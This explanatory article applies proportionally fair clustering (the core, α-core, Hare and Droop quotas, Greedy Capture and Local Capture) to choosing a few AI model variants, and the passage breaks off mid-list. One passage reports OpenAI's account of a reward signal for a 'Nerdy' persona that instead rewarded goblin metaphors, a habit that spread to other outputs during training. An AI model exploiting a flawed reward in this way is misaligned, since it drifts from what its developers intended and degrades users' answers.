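# Proportionally fair clustering for choosing a small set of AI model variants

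## Why is choosing a few model variants a clustering problem?

Clustering sorts points into a few groups so that points in the same group lie close together. In centroid clustering, one point, the centre, represents each group, so the task is to choose the centres. Proportionally fair clustering also requires that, when k centres are chosen, no group making up 1/k of the points has another available centre that is closer to every member than any of the chosen centres is. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) proposed this condition, with examples such as deciding where to build public parks.

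AI developers face a problem with the same structure. People want different things from an AI system, and a developer can adapt the system to them by training a reward model, training a policy, or writing a persona. A reward model predicts how much a person would like a given output and serves as the target for further training. A policy is the model that answers or acts. A persona is a described character or style for one underlying model. All three count as variants here. A developer that can maintain only k variants has to choose which k to offer, and each user's best option is whichever of those k suits them most.

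### One variant, one per user, or k

The simplest choice is a single variant for everybody. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pools many people's judgements and fits one reward model to them, as though everyone had the same preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a shared policy often neglects minority preferences.

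At the other extreme, every user gets their own variant. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes fitting a separate reward model to each user's comparisons between behaviours, with the aim of giving each user a personalised policy. If feedback were plentiful and testing were free, there would be little reason to do anything else.

But a single user typically supplies only a few labels, some of them wrong, and a reward model fitted to so little data is unstable. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) add in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that per-user preference data is costly to collect and may go out of date as people change their minds. Pooling the labels of similar users gives a reward model more data to fit.

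Each variant also adds costs. Kim, Moondra and colleagues list training, storage, serving and general operational overhead, and note that evaluating each model by human review or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) is expensive too. In robotics, the law can require such checks. Kim, Lee and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, which the US Food and Drug Administration regulates as prescription devices, with requirements for software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Learning a separate controller for every patient would multiply that work. Their method lets the deployer set the number of policies, and set it lower where regulation is stricter.

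Kim, Lee and colleagues report that a small k can serve people better than either extreme. In four simulated locomotion environments with sparse and noisy feedback, policies trained for clusters of users beat both a single shared policy and per-user policies on three measures of social welfare. This is decent evidence for pooling when labels are scarce, but weak evidence about the case where labels are abundant, since per-user training would then be expected to catch up. Results on language are thinner. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 annotators of text summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models picked the preferred summary in 53.2% and 52.7% of test pairs, against 52.1% for one model trained on everyone. All three figures are close to guessing, and the gain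 is too small to be strong evidence for clustering.

Some methods already change the balance between objectives while the model is generating text, with no new training, so training costs may not always limit the number of variants. Kim, Moondra and colleagues argue that a short catalogue is useful even then. The provider still has to examine what each setting does, and users often cannot state what they want in numbers. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce behaviour they did not intend, and is better off picking from a menu of presets. This seems right, and it suggests that cheap training alone would not make k large.

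ChatGPT has a menu of this kind. OpenAI's help page lists a Default personality and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) described the same seven on 20 October 2026. A personality changes the model's style and tone but not its abilities or safety rules. Alongside the menu, users can personalise ChatGPT with custom instructions, saved memories and separate controls for traits such as warmth.

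An eighth style, Nerdy, shows how an extra variant can cause problems beyond its own upkeep. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style, but the signal turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in outputs without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. The clustering model does not account for this kind of leakage because it treats each variant as fixed, whatever else the developer offers.

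### The formal model

Chen and colleagues start from a set N of n individuals and a set M of m possible centres. In the present setting the individuals are users, and M is the candidate set, meaning all the variants that the developer could choose. Users and candidates lie together in a preference space. The distance d(i, x) stands for how badly candidate x suits user i, with zero for a perfect fit. The developer chooses a set X of k candidates, and a user's loss is the distance to the nearest one:

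Dᵢ(X) = min { d(i, x) : x in X }

This formula assumes that only the best available variant matters to a user, so a second good one adds nothing. It also assumes that users find their best variant, which is optimistic if they have to look for it in a settings menu. Komando's impression is that most people have never opened ChatGPT's settings menu.

The distances must also obey the triangle inequality: for any three points, going from the first to the third by way of the second is never shorter than going directly. This sounds like bookkeeping, but it is a substantive claim about people. Only the distances between users and variants have an obvious meaning here, so it helps to write the requirement for two users, i and j, and two variants, x and y:

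d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x)

Suppose Ana and Ben both like variant y, and Ben also likes x. The triangle inequality then implies that Ana cannot detest x. If Ana and Ben are each at distance 1 from y, and Ben is at distance 1 from x, Ana's distance to x is at most 3. Real tastes will sometimes break this rule. For example, Ana and Ben may agree completely about a terse style while Ben enjoys sarcasm that Ana can't stand. The approximation guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for their algorithm uses the triangle inequality, so it holds only to the extent that preferences satisfy that inequality.

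### What a point stands for

Kim, Moondra and colleagues take a fixed list of reward functions, say for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, and describe a user by a weight on each. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Each variant also has a weight vector, the one the developer trained it for, so users and variants are points in the same space.

A policy fits a user well if it was trained for weights close to the user's own in this space. Suppose a user has weights v, the developer trains a policy for weights w, and each weight differs between v and w by at most δ. Let R be the largest total of absolute expected rewards that any policy attains.

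1. For any one policy, the score under v and the score under w differ by at most δR, because each reward enters the two scores with weights at most δ apart.
2. The policy trained for w scores at least as well under w as the policy that would be ideal for v.
3. Going back to the user's own weights v, each of the two scores can move by at most δR. So the user loses at most 2δR by receiving the policy trained for w.

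That shortfall, the reward a user loses by getting the best offered variant instead of the best possible one, is the user's regret. The distance between weight vectors therefore sets an upper bound on regret, but two users at the same distance from a variant may lose quite different amounts. Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound, which also allows for proportional differences between weights.

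With policies, a natural position for a user is the policy that would serve that user best, and the distance to another policy is how much worse that policy would do. In practice, nobody knows the ideal policy, so Kim, Lee and colleagues give users no coordinates. Each user marks some stretches of robot movement as good or bad, and the method treats a user as close to a group's reward model when the model predicts those marks well. It then trains one policy per group.

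A persona can be represented as a point in a space of traits. ChatGPT's extra controls give a crude version of such a space, with four traits (warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists) that can each be set to More, Default or Less. A user who wants short, plain answers is presumably close to the Efficient persona and far from the Friendly one. Whether a trait such as emoji use should count as much as warmth is a separate question, and so is how to learn distances from what people say or choose.

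### Which variants the developer can choose from

Sometimes every user's own position is an admissible variant, because the developer can train a reward model to match any one user and then offer it to everybody. Chen and colleagues write this case as M = N. In other cases the developer has a fixed list of candidates, such as a dozen trained models that have passed testing, and will release k of them. These candidates need not lie near any user.

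The guarantees differ between an arbitrary list of candidates and M = N. For an arbitrary list, Chen and colleagues construct a population in which, for every choice of k variants, some group of at least n/k users could each at least halve their distance by switching to the same other candidate. Their construction for M = N gives a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, so each member of the group could cut their distance by at least a third.

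A fixed list also carries a risk that these factors do not measure. The fairness condition compares the chosen variants only with other candidates. If nothing on the list suits a third of the users, they have no better candidate to propose, so a choice can fully satisfy the condition and still serve them badly. This is less likely when M = N, because any member of a tight group is a candidate close to all the others. With a fixed list, how fair the result is depends heavily on which candidates were included before clustering.

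### Three classical objectives

The standard ways of choosing centres each turn the users' losses into one number and make it as small as possible.

- The k-median objective is the total loss: Σᵢ Dᵢ(X).
- The k-means objective is the total of the squared losses, so that one large loss counts for more than several small ones with the same sum: Σᵢ Dᵢ(X)².
- The k-center objective is the largest loss that any user suffers: maxᵢ Dᵢ(X).

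The k-median, k-means and k-center objectives can select different variants even in a small case. For example, four users are at position 0 on a line and one is at position 10, variants are available at every whole number from 0 to 10, and k = 1. The best k-median choice is 0, which gives the four users a loss of 0 and the fifth a loss of 10. The best k-means choice is 2, and the best k-center choice is 5, which gives everyone a loss of 5.

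None of the three accounts for whether a group gets variants in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues give an example with three groups, each containing a third of the points, and k = 3. Group A fills a large sphere very far from the others, while groups B and C fill two tiny spheres close to each other. The k-means and k-median optima both put two centres in A and leave B and C to share the third, although placing one in the middle of each group seems reasonable. This happens because splitting A reduces distances more than sharing a centre increases them for B and C.

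For model variants, this means that two thirds of the users share one variant while the remaining third gets two, only because the members of that third differ more among themselves. Someone who cares only about total loss can accept this, since the total is lower. But the users in B can reasonably object, because they are a third of the population, three variants are available, and a variant in the middle of B would suit them far better. Proportional fairness rules out choices that leave a group with this kind of objection.

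### The other meaning of "fair clustering"

Much of the literature on fair clustering is about a different goal, called balance. The points carry known labels, such as red and blue for two demographic groups, and every cluster must contain roughly the same mix of labels as the whole population. Chen and colleagues explain that the purpose is to extract features that do not reveal which group a person belongs to, so that predictions based on them treat the groups alike.

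This would be an odd requirement for a menu of model variants, because each variant would have to serve the same demographic mix, even if that meant steering some users away from the variant they like best. Proportional fairness assumes that users want a good fit, and it specifies no groups in advance. Its guarantee covers every possible set of users that is large enough. Such a set can cut across demographic categories, as when a seventh of users want blunt answers. The guarantee also works where the developer does not know, or may not record, who belongs to a protected group.

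The size threshold has a drawback when the points being clustered are people. A minority smaller than 1/k of the users has no claim to a variant of its own, however badly the chosen ones fit. Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that a few outliers cannot claim a centre, and it is one when the outliers are stray data points. With seven variants, the threshold is about 14%. If shares of responses are any guide to shares of users, Nerdy, with 2.5% of responses, would have fallen far short of it.

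## When is a set of k variants proportionally fair?

Suppose a developer has chosen a set X of k variants, and some users would all prefer a candidate y that the developer left out. Chen and colleagues treat this as a valid objection if the group is large enough for its share of the k variants to come to at least one. A set S of users is a blocking coalition against X if both of these hold:

- S contains at least n/k users;
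- some candidate y satisfies d(i, y) < Dᵢ(X) for every user i in S.

If n/k is not a whole number, the group needs the next whole number of users. The core is the set of choices with no blocking coalition. Chen and colleagues call such a choice "proportional". According to *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026), Ebadian and Micha introduced the name "core" for this condition later, in a 2025 paper. Economists use the word for the outcomes that no group could improve on by acting alone with its own resources.

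Here the resource is an equal share of the k variants for each of the n users, so n/k users together hold enough for one variant. A blocking coalition could therefore claim y using only its own members' shares, and all its members would prefer y to what they have. The definition does not account for which variant would be removed to make room for y, or how that would affect the users who rely on it.

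A choice is in the core if, for every candidate y, fewer than n/k users are closer to y than to any chosen variant. This is easy to test because the users who prefer y form the largest group that could object in its favour, so there is no need to search through all possible groups.

As Chen and colleagues point out, pleasing one member of a large group is not enough to make a set proportionally fair, because the remaining members may still be numerous enough to object. But a group of slightly fewer than n/k users has no valid objection, even if they all prefer the same missing candidate. With k = 3, that group could be nearly a third of the population.

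### The α-core

For some populations every choice has a blocking coalition against it, so Chen and colleagues also define a weaker condition with a factor α of at least 1. A choice X is in the α-core if there is no group of at least n/k users with a candidate y such that

α · d(i, y) < Dᵢ(X) for every user i in the group.

With α = 1 this is the core. With α = 2, a group has an objection only if one candidate would more than halve every member's distance. The strength of an objection therefore depends on the member who gains least. If y would cut three users' distances to a tenth but a fourth user's only to a half, and the group is large enough only with all four, the objection has a factor of 2, not 10. Older papers write ρ for this factor and call the choice "ρ-proportional".

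### Why larger groups add nothing

If n/k users can demand one variant, perhaps 2n/k users should be able to demand two. There might be a pair of candidates that would please them all even though no single candidate would. Chen and colleagues in fact start from this broader definition. Writing q for n/k rounded up, they let a group of at least rq users block X if some set Y of at most r candidates gives Dᵢ(Y) < Dᵢ(X) for every member. They then observe that the broader definition rules out exactly the same choices as the one with a single candidate. The reason is the pigeonhole principle:

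1. Sort the members of the group by which candidate in Y is nearest to them. This produces at most r subgroups.
2. The group has at least rq members, so at least one subgroup has q or more.
3. Let y be the candidate that this subgroup shares. For each of its members, d(i, y) = Dᵢ(Y), which is less than Dᵢ(X).

The subgroup is therefore a blocking coalition on its own, with y as its candidate. So if no group can object in favour of a single candidate, no larger group can object in favour of several.

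The last step works because a user's loss depends only on the nearest variant. If users also valued a second good variant, a large group could gain from a pair of candidates without any subgroup gaining from one of them alone. Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) object in *Proportionally Representative Clustering* that the core can leave a large group with far fewer variants than its size would suggest.

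### A worked example

Suppose there are 12 users on a line and k = 3. Four users are at position 0, four are at 1, and one each is at 20, 24, 36 and 40. The candidates are the users' own positions. Since n/k = 4, any four users who prefer the same unchosen candidate can object.

All three classical objectives put one variant at 0 or 1, one at 20 or 24, and one at 36 or 40. The table compares one such choice with a choice that gives the users at 0 and at 1 a variant each.

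| Chosen variants | Total loss (k-median) | Total squared loss (k-means) | Largest loss (k-center) | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 24, 36} | 12 | 36 | 4 | No |
| {0, 1, 24} | 32 | 416 | 16 | Yes |

Moving a variant from 1 to 36 raises the losses of four users by 1 each and lowers the losses of the users at 36 and 40 by 12 each. The move improves all three objectives, but it leaves eight of the 12 users sharing one variant while the other four have two.

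The choice {0, 24, 36} is not in the core, because the four users at 1 have a loss of 1 and the candidate at 1 would reduce it to 0. Since α · 0 is less than 1 for every α, the choice is not in any α-core either. If the candidate at 1 were at 0.8 instead, it would reduce those users' loss only to 0.2. The choice would then be in the 5-core, but not in the α-core for any smaller α.

The choice {0, 1, 24} is in the core. The users at 0, 1 and 24 already have a loss of 0, so only three users could gain from any other candidate, and an objection needs four. The same reasoning applies if any of the other four positions replaces 24. No other choice is in the core, because it would leave out 0 or 1 and four users would object.

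The classical objectives can still choose an unfair set when more variants are allowed. With k = 5, k-means gives each of the last four users their own variant and makes the eight users at 0 and 1 share the fifth. Three users are now enough to object, so the four without a variant at their position still block the choice.

The set {0, 1, 24} is not obviously better than {0, 24, 36}. It puts four users 1 closer to a variant and two users 12 farther away. The four users at 1 can defend it with the same argument as group B in the earlier example with three spheres. The strength of that argument depends on whether a distance of 12 for one user really is worse than a distance of 1 for another.

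### The conflict with the classical objectives

Chen and colleagues give a six-user instance in which requiring a core choice can increase the total distance by an arbitrarily large factor. Two users are at a, two at b, one at c and one at d, and k = 3. The users' positions are again the candidates. The distance between a and b is 1, and every other distance is a very large number L.

An objection needs two users, so the two users at a can object to any choice that leaves out a, and the two at b can object to any choice that leaves out b. Every core choice therefore contains both a and b, which leaves one variant for c and d. If that variant serves one of these points, the user at the other has a loss of L. Minimizing any of the classical objectives instead gives c, d and one of a or b. The total loss is then 2 instead of L, the total squared loss is 2 instead of L², and the largest loss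 is 1 instead of L. As L grows, every core choice becomes arbitrarily bad on all three objectives.

*Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) defines the price of fairness as the cost of the best choice that satisfies a fairness constraint divided by the cost of the best choice without it. In the 12-user example, the price of staying in the core is about 2.7 for k-median and 11.6 for k-means. In the six-user instance, it is unbounded. Accepting an approximation does not help, because any choice that omits a or b leaves a pair of users at distance 1 when they could have distance 0, which no approximation factor α allows.

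This is a hard case for the core as an idea of fairness, because the core requires a choice that gives two users a slightly better fit and one user something useless. The disagreement is partly about whose loss should matter. Dickerson and colleagues describe k-median as the utilitarian objective and k-center, which judges a choice by its worst-off person, as the Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls. Chen and colleagues accept k-median and k-means as measures of overall quality but regard k-center as a competing notion of fairness. A Rawlsian would give priority to whichever of c and d goes without, while the core gives a single user no claim.

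Experiments are needed to find out how often the conflict is this severe. On three data sets, Chen and colleagues compared k-means++, a standard k-means algorithm, with their own heuristic that searches for fair choices.

- On measurements of 150 iris flowers, both methods always found a choice in the core, with similar k-means costs.
- On records of 768 diabetes patients, k-means++ did not always find one. The heuristic always got within a factor of 1.01, at a higher k-means cost that was generally of the same order of magnitude.
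- On a sample of 100,000 network-traffic records, the two methods were three to four orders of magnitude apart, with k-means++ far worse on fairness and the heuristic far worse on k-means cost. Chen and colleagues suspect that outliers explain this.

Later experiments found smaller losses from requiring fairness. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, report that traditional algorithms were highly unfair on real data and that a fairer algorithm did only modestly worse on the usual objectives. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, also report only a slight loss. But in both papers' settings, people care about who else is in their cluster, and users of a model variant mostly do not. None of this data describes preferences over AI models either, so the loss for a menu of variants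 could be small or very large.

### Other properties of the core

If a choice is in the core, no other choice of k variants would make every user strictly better off. Economists call this property weak Pareto optimality. It follows from the pigeonhole argument, because if such an alternative existed, at least n/k users would share one of its k variants and form a blocking coalition.

The core is a weak requirement. Suppose nine users are at 0, three are at 10, and k = 3. The developer offers one variant at 0 and two others so far away that nobody uses them. The three users at 10 are one short of the four they need to block this choice, so it is in the core. Replacing an unused variant with one at 10 would help those three users and harm nobody, but the core does not require it.

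Multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the core unchanged, which Chen and colleagues list as an advantage. The α-core also stays the same if the developer multiplies each user's distances by a different positive number, because each inequality in the definition compares two distances from the same user. This is useful if one user rates every mismatch as severe and another rates most as minor. A k-median choice could change completely after such a rescaling. However, the core also ignores real differences in how much people lose, which is why it does so badly in the six-user instance. Rescaling users separately may also break the triangle inequality and so invalidate the proofs that depend on it.

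A related condition, the transferable core, does add up losses across users. Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, describe it as comparing a group's total distance to the chosen variants with its total distance to a new candidate, so some members may lose if others gain more. This condition can distinguish between choices that are both in the core, such as {0, 1, 20} and {0, 1, 24} in the 12-user example. Under {0, 1, 20}, the last four users have a total loss of 40, and the candidate at 24 would reduce it to 32. They can therefore object as a group, although the user at 20 would be worse off. Kellerhals and Peters prove that every core choice satisfies an approximate form of this condition. For example, no single candidate can reduce the total distance for a group of at least 2n/k users by more than a factor of four.

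Outliers have little influence on the core. If the user at 40 in the 12-user example moves to 4,000, optimizing any of the three classical objectives assigns one of the three variants to that user alone. The core still consists of the sets that contain 0, 1 and any one of the other positions.

The core protects large groups without needing a list of them. Socially fair clustering, which Dickerson and colleagues describe, instead minimises the largest average loss in any listed group. It can protect even a small group, such as 2% of users, but only if someone has listed the group and recorded who belongs to it.

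### Hare and Droop quotas

The threshold of n/k users is called the Hare quota in the theory of elections with several winners. The Droop quota, which goes back to an 1881 paper by Henry Droop, requires more than n/(k+1) users. In *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, Kellerhals and Peters (2025) note that most research on proportional clustering uses the Hare quota, whereas real elections more often use the Droop quota, as Scottish council elections do.

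Droop's threshold is as low as a quota can reasonably be. If k separate groups each contain more than n/(k+1) users, fewer than n/(k+1) users remain, so at most k separate groups can qualify. If exactly n/(k+1) users were enough, k+1 equal groups far apart from one another would all qualify, and any set of k variants would leave at least one group without a variant close to it.

The two quotas differ most when k is small. With k = 1, a blocking coalition under the Hare quota must include every user. Cookson, Deltl and Oh point out that any weakly Pareto optimal variant is then in the core, so a developer with one shared policy could satisfy the condition even if 99% of users preferred the same alternative. Under the Droop quota, any strict majority can object. With 12 users and k = 3, however, both quotas require four users.

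Every group that meets the Hare quota also meets the Droop quota. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) note in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that a choice in the α-Droop core, which is defined with the Droop quota, is therefore always in the α-core. Kellerhals and Peters show that the approximation guarantee for Greedy Capture, the ball-growing algorithm of Chen and colleagues, also holds under the Droop quota. The Droop quota seems the better default for choosing variants because it protects more groups and known algorithms work with it.

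| Number of variants k | Smallest share with a claim (Hare) | Share a group must exceed (Droop) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 2.4% |

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the Hare quota to an AI system that consults simulated people before it answers. If the system consults 10 out of 1,000, a group needs at least 100 members to have a claim.

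### Groups below the quota

The main objection to the core is that it guarantees nothing to groups below the quota. Chen and colleagues give an example with k = 2 and two clear clusters, containing 40% and 60% of the points. Their algorithm may place both centres in the larger cluster. The result is still proportional, because 40% is below the quota of half the points.

Suppose 30% of users are at 0, 30% at 1 and 40% at 100, with candidates at those three positions. Under the Hare quota, {0, 1} and {0, 100} are both in the core. But {0, 100} is clearly better, because it leaves 30% of users at distance 1 from the nearest variant, while {0, 1} leaves 40% at distance 99. The Droop quota rules out {0, 1} because the users at 100 are more than a third of the total, and it keeps {0, 100} because the users at 1 are less than a third.

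The Droop quota does not remove the objection, because a group can fall just below that threshold too. The users without a claim need not be a small minority. Suppose k = 3 and there are ten groups of users, two with 30% of the population each and eight with 5% each. Each group agrees perfectly on one candidate, and all the groups are equally far from one another. Under the Hare quota no group has a claim, so a developer could serve three of the 5% groups and ignore the other 85% of users, and its choice would still be in the core. Under the Droop quota both 30% groups must get a variant, but any of the small groups can have the third.

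Users in small groups do have some individual protection if every user's position is a candidate. Kellerhals and Peters connect the core to a condition called individual fairness, which concerns the distance r(j) that user j has to go before at least n/k users, including j, are within reach. They prove that a core choice always has a variant within 2r(j) of user j:

1. At least n/k users are within r(j) of j, and they could all ask for a variant at j's position.
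2. They are not a blocking coalition, so at least one of them, i, already has a variant no farther away than j is. That distance is at most r(j).
3. Going from j to i and then to that variant covers at most 2r(j).

For a choice in the α-core, the same steps give (1 + α)r(j). This helps a user with unusual tastes who is still fairly close to many others, but it does little for a small, isolated group, because r(j) then includes the whole gap to the rest of the population.

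### Raising k or optimising within the core

Raising k until the quota is small enough would answer the objection in principle, but the required k grows quickly as groups get smaller. A group with 5% of users has a claim only when k is at least 20, and a group with 2.5%, the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's responses, only when k is at least 40. Testing and maintaining 40 variants would defeat much of the purpose of a short menu. A modest increase in k may also do nothing for the users it is meant to help. With k = 4 in the 12-user example, {0, 1, 20, 24} is in the core, but the users at 36 and 40 are still 12 and 16 away from the nearest variant.

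Extra variants are more useful if the developer keeps the original threshold and chooses the additions to reduce losses. Chen and colleagues tried this on the network-traffic data. They combined the centres from their fair heuristic with those from k-means++, then removed centres one at a time while keeping the fairness factor within 1.2 times the heuristic's and the k-means objective within 1.5 times that of k-means++. For k up to 10, they needed at most k + 3 centres. So a few extra centres removed most of the conflict between fairness and the k-means objective on the data set where it was most severe. Three extra variants can still be a large relative increase, since going from seven to ten means testing over 40% more models.

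Another reply is to choose the fair set that does best on a second objective. This deals with the 40/60 example, where minimising total loss within the core selects {0, 100}, and also replaces variants that nobody uses. Finding the best fair set exactly may be impractical, but Chen and colleagues prove that a linear program can find a set with at most eight times its total loss if the developer accepts a weaker fairness factor. Kellerhals and Peters add that existing methods for optimising k-means together with individual fairness also give approximate proportional fairness.

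The second objective still gives small groups no guarantee. Minimising total loss favours large groups, so a group with 5% of users may miss out. If the developer knows which small groups concern it, it could choose the set in the core that minimises the largest average loss among them. This requires labels for those groups, but everyone else keeps the core guarantee, which doesn't depend on labels. This is probably the most sensible combination for a developer that cannot add more variants. It cannot help in the six-user instance, because every choice in the core leaves c or d at distance L. A fourth variant would reduce everyone's loss to zero in that instance.

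## How is a fair set computed and checked?

Chen and colleagues prove that their ball-growing algorithm, Greedy Capture, finds a choice in the (1+√2)-core (roughly the 2.41-core) for any set of users and candidates. They also give a quick way to measure the fairness of a choice made by any other method.

### Greedy Capture

The algorithm grows a ball around every candidate, all at the same rate. Each ball contains the users within the current radius of its candidate. Every user starts out unassigned.

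1. When the ball around an unchosen candidate contains at least n/k unassigned users, the algorithm opens that candidate (adds it to the chosen set) and marks those users as assigned.
2. The balls around open variants keep growing, and any unassigned user they reach becomes assigned too.
3. The algorithm stops when nobody is unassigned.

The algorithm uses the assignments only to keep track of users while it runs. When it finishes, each user takes the nearest chosen variant, even if that variant opened after another variant's ball had already reached the user.

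In the 12-user example, k = 3 and there are four users at 0, four at 1, and one each at 20, 24, 36 and 40. At radius 0, the balls around 0 and 1 contain four users each, so the algorithm opens both variants. At radius 16, the ball around 24 reaches the user at 40 and the ball around 36 reaches the user at 20, so each contains all four remaining users. The algorithm opens 24 or 36, depending on how it breaks ties, and either result is in the core.

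Greedy Capture never opens more than k variants, because each opening assigns at least n/k previously unassigned users and there are only n users. Under the Droop quota, k+1 openings would need more than n users, so the limit is still k. Kellerhals and Peters point out that the fairness proof works for any quota that limits openings to k.

Greedy Capture may also open fewer than k variants. Suppose the user at 20 were at 10 instead. The growing ball around 1 would reach that user at radius 9, leaving three unassigned users, too few to make up a quota. The algorithm would return only {0, 1}, which is not in the core because the last four users would all be closer to a variant at 10. The developer can fill the empty place, since an extra variant cannot increase anyone's loss. In this example, adding any of the four remaining positions gives a choice in the core.

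In their paper on combining centroid and non-centroid clustering, Cookson and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if balls stop growing once they open, as long as users can switch to their nearest variant at the end. That version does better in this example. The user at 10 stays unassigned until radius 16, when the ball around 24 contains all four remaining users, and the algorithm returns {0, 1, 24}.

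Although the radius grows smoothly in the description, a program only has to consider radii at which some ball reaches a new user. The running time is roughly proportional to m times n, the number of candidate–user pairs. With 50 candidates and 100,000 users, there are five million distances, which a computer can process easily, but determining those distances in the first place is much harder.

### Why the factor is 1 + √2

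Chen and colleagues prove the guarantee by contradiction. Let X be the set that Greedy Capture returns, and suppose that some group S of at least n/k users has a candidate y with

(1 + √2) · d(i, y) < Dᵢ(X) for every user i in S.

Let f be the member of S farthest from y, and let r be the distance between them.

Suppose first that no chosen variant is within r of any member of S. Then all the members are still unassigned when the balls reach radius r. The ball around y contains all of them by then, so the algorithm must have opened y. But then y is a chosen variant within r of every member, which contradicts the assumption.

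So some chosen variant x is within r of some member i. This limits what i and f could gain from switching to y.

1. User i has a loss of at most r, so switching improves i's distance by a factor of at most r / d(i, y).
2. Going from f to y, from y to i and from i to x covers at most r + d(i, y) + r. By the triangle inequality, f's loss is no more than that. Since f is at distance r from y, switching improves f's distance by a factor of at most 2 + d(i, y) / r.
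3. Write z for r / d(i, y). The two limits are then z and 2 + 1/z, so at least one of the two users improves by no more than min(z, 2 + 1/z).

As z grows, z itself rises and 2 + 1/z falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Setting z = 2 + 1/z gives z² − 2z − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is 1 + √2. One of the two users therefore improves by at most that factor, although the assumption was that everyone in S improves by more. (If i is exactly at y, the limit for f is 2, and the conclusion still holds.)

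A cleverer proof could not lower this factor, because Chen and colleagues also give an instance on which the algorithm reaches it. There are six users, four candidates and three places, so two users make a quota. The instance consists of two identical areas extremely far apart, each with three users and two candidates. These are the distances in one area, simplified slightly so that two balls fill at the same moment:

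| User | Distance to x₁ | Distance to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 + √2 |
| a₂ | √2 − 1 | 1 |
| a₃ | 1 + √2 | 1 |

At radius 1, the ball around x₁ contains a₁ and a₂, while the ball around x₂ contains a₂ and a₃. If the algorithm opens x₂, a₁ is left over and x₁ can no longer gather two unassigned users. However, a₁ and a₂ would both gain by a factor of 1 + √2 by switching to x₁. The same thing happens in the other area. The algorithm leaves the third place empty, but filling it would satisfy only one of the two pairs. Tiny changes to the distances make x₂ open without a tie and keep the factor arbitrarily close to 1 + √2.

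Opening x₁ and its counterpart in the other area would have given a choice in the core, since only a₃ would then prefer x₂. So the bad factor is avoidable with these preferences, and it comes from the order in which the balls fill.

The guarantee improves to a factor of 2 for straight-line distances, a result that Kellerhals and Peters credit to Micha and Shah. In *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*, Cookson and colleagues prove that a 2-core choice exists even for other distances when every user's position is a candidate. They leave open whether an algorithm can find one in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size).

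### Users with two needs

The model represents each user as a single point, but a person may want a terse variant for programming and a warm one for personal advice. *Fair Transit Stop Placement* (Aziz, Gai and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which shuttle passengers need one stop near their starting point and another near their destination. The paper applies Greedy Capture to all the endpoints as though each belonged to a different person. If the ride between stops counts as zero distance, the factor is still 1 + √2, but a group must be twice the usual minimum size for the guarantee to cover it.

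The same reasoning works for users whose loss is the sum of their losses on two tasks. If a user's total loss falls by more than a given factor, the loss on at least one of the tasks must fall by more than that factor. So if 2n/k users could all gain that much from one new variant, at least 2n/k of the 2n task points would too. This is a full quota of points, and Greedy Capture ensures that the points in a full quota can't all gain by more than a factor of 1 + √2 from one new variant.

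### Local Capture

Greedy Capture can miss the core even when a core choice exists, as in the example with a user at 10. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a second method, Local Capture, which takes a target α from the developer and searches for a choice in the α-core.

1. Start with any k variants.
2. Go through the candidates. For each candidate y, count the users for whom α · d(i, y) < Dᵢ(X).
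3. If the count is at least n/k, remove the chosen variant that is nearest for the fewest users and put y in its place.
4. Keep going until a full pass through the candidates produces no swap.

Suppose the method starts from {0, 24, 36} in the 12-user example with α = 1. It finds that four users prefer the candidate at 1. The variant at 0 is nearest for eight users, and the variants at 24 and 36 are nearest for two each, so the method replaces the variant at 24 or 36 with the candidate at 1. The new set is a core choice, so the method stops.

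If Local Capture stops, its result is in the α-core, because it has checked every candidate and found no group large enough to object. But it can swap forever when α is below 2, because Chen and colleagues' population in which some group can always halve its distances has no α-core choice for any such α. In their experiments, they searched for the smallest α at which it stopped within a few passes. Each pass is also slower than a whole run of Greedy Capture, taking time at most proportional to m times n².

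Local Capture chooses which variant to remove based only on how many users each has, so it may remove a variant whose few users have no tolerable alternative. But it can start from the set of variants a developer already offers, which may be more practical than building a new set, since each swap replaces only one variant.

### Keeping the total loss low

Greedy Capture does not account for total loss, as the example with clusters of 40% and 60% showed. Chen and colleagues' linear program minimises total loss subject to a fairness constraint. A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear, and computers can solve large ones efficiently.

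The program has a number oⱼ between 0 and 1 for how far candidate j is open, and a number sᵢⱼ for the share of user i's service that comes from j. It minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j) · sᵢⱼ under these constraints:

- each user's shares sum to 1;
- sᵢⱼ is at most oⱼ, so nobody relies on a variant more than it is open;
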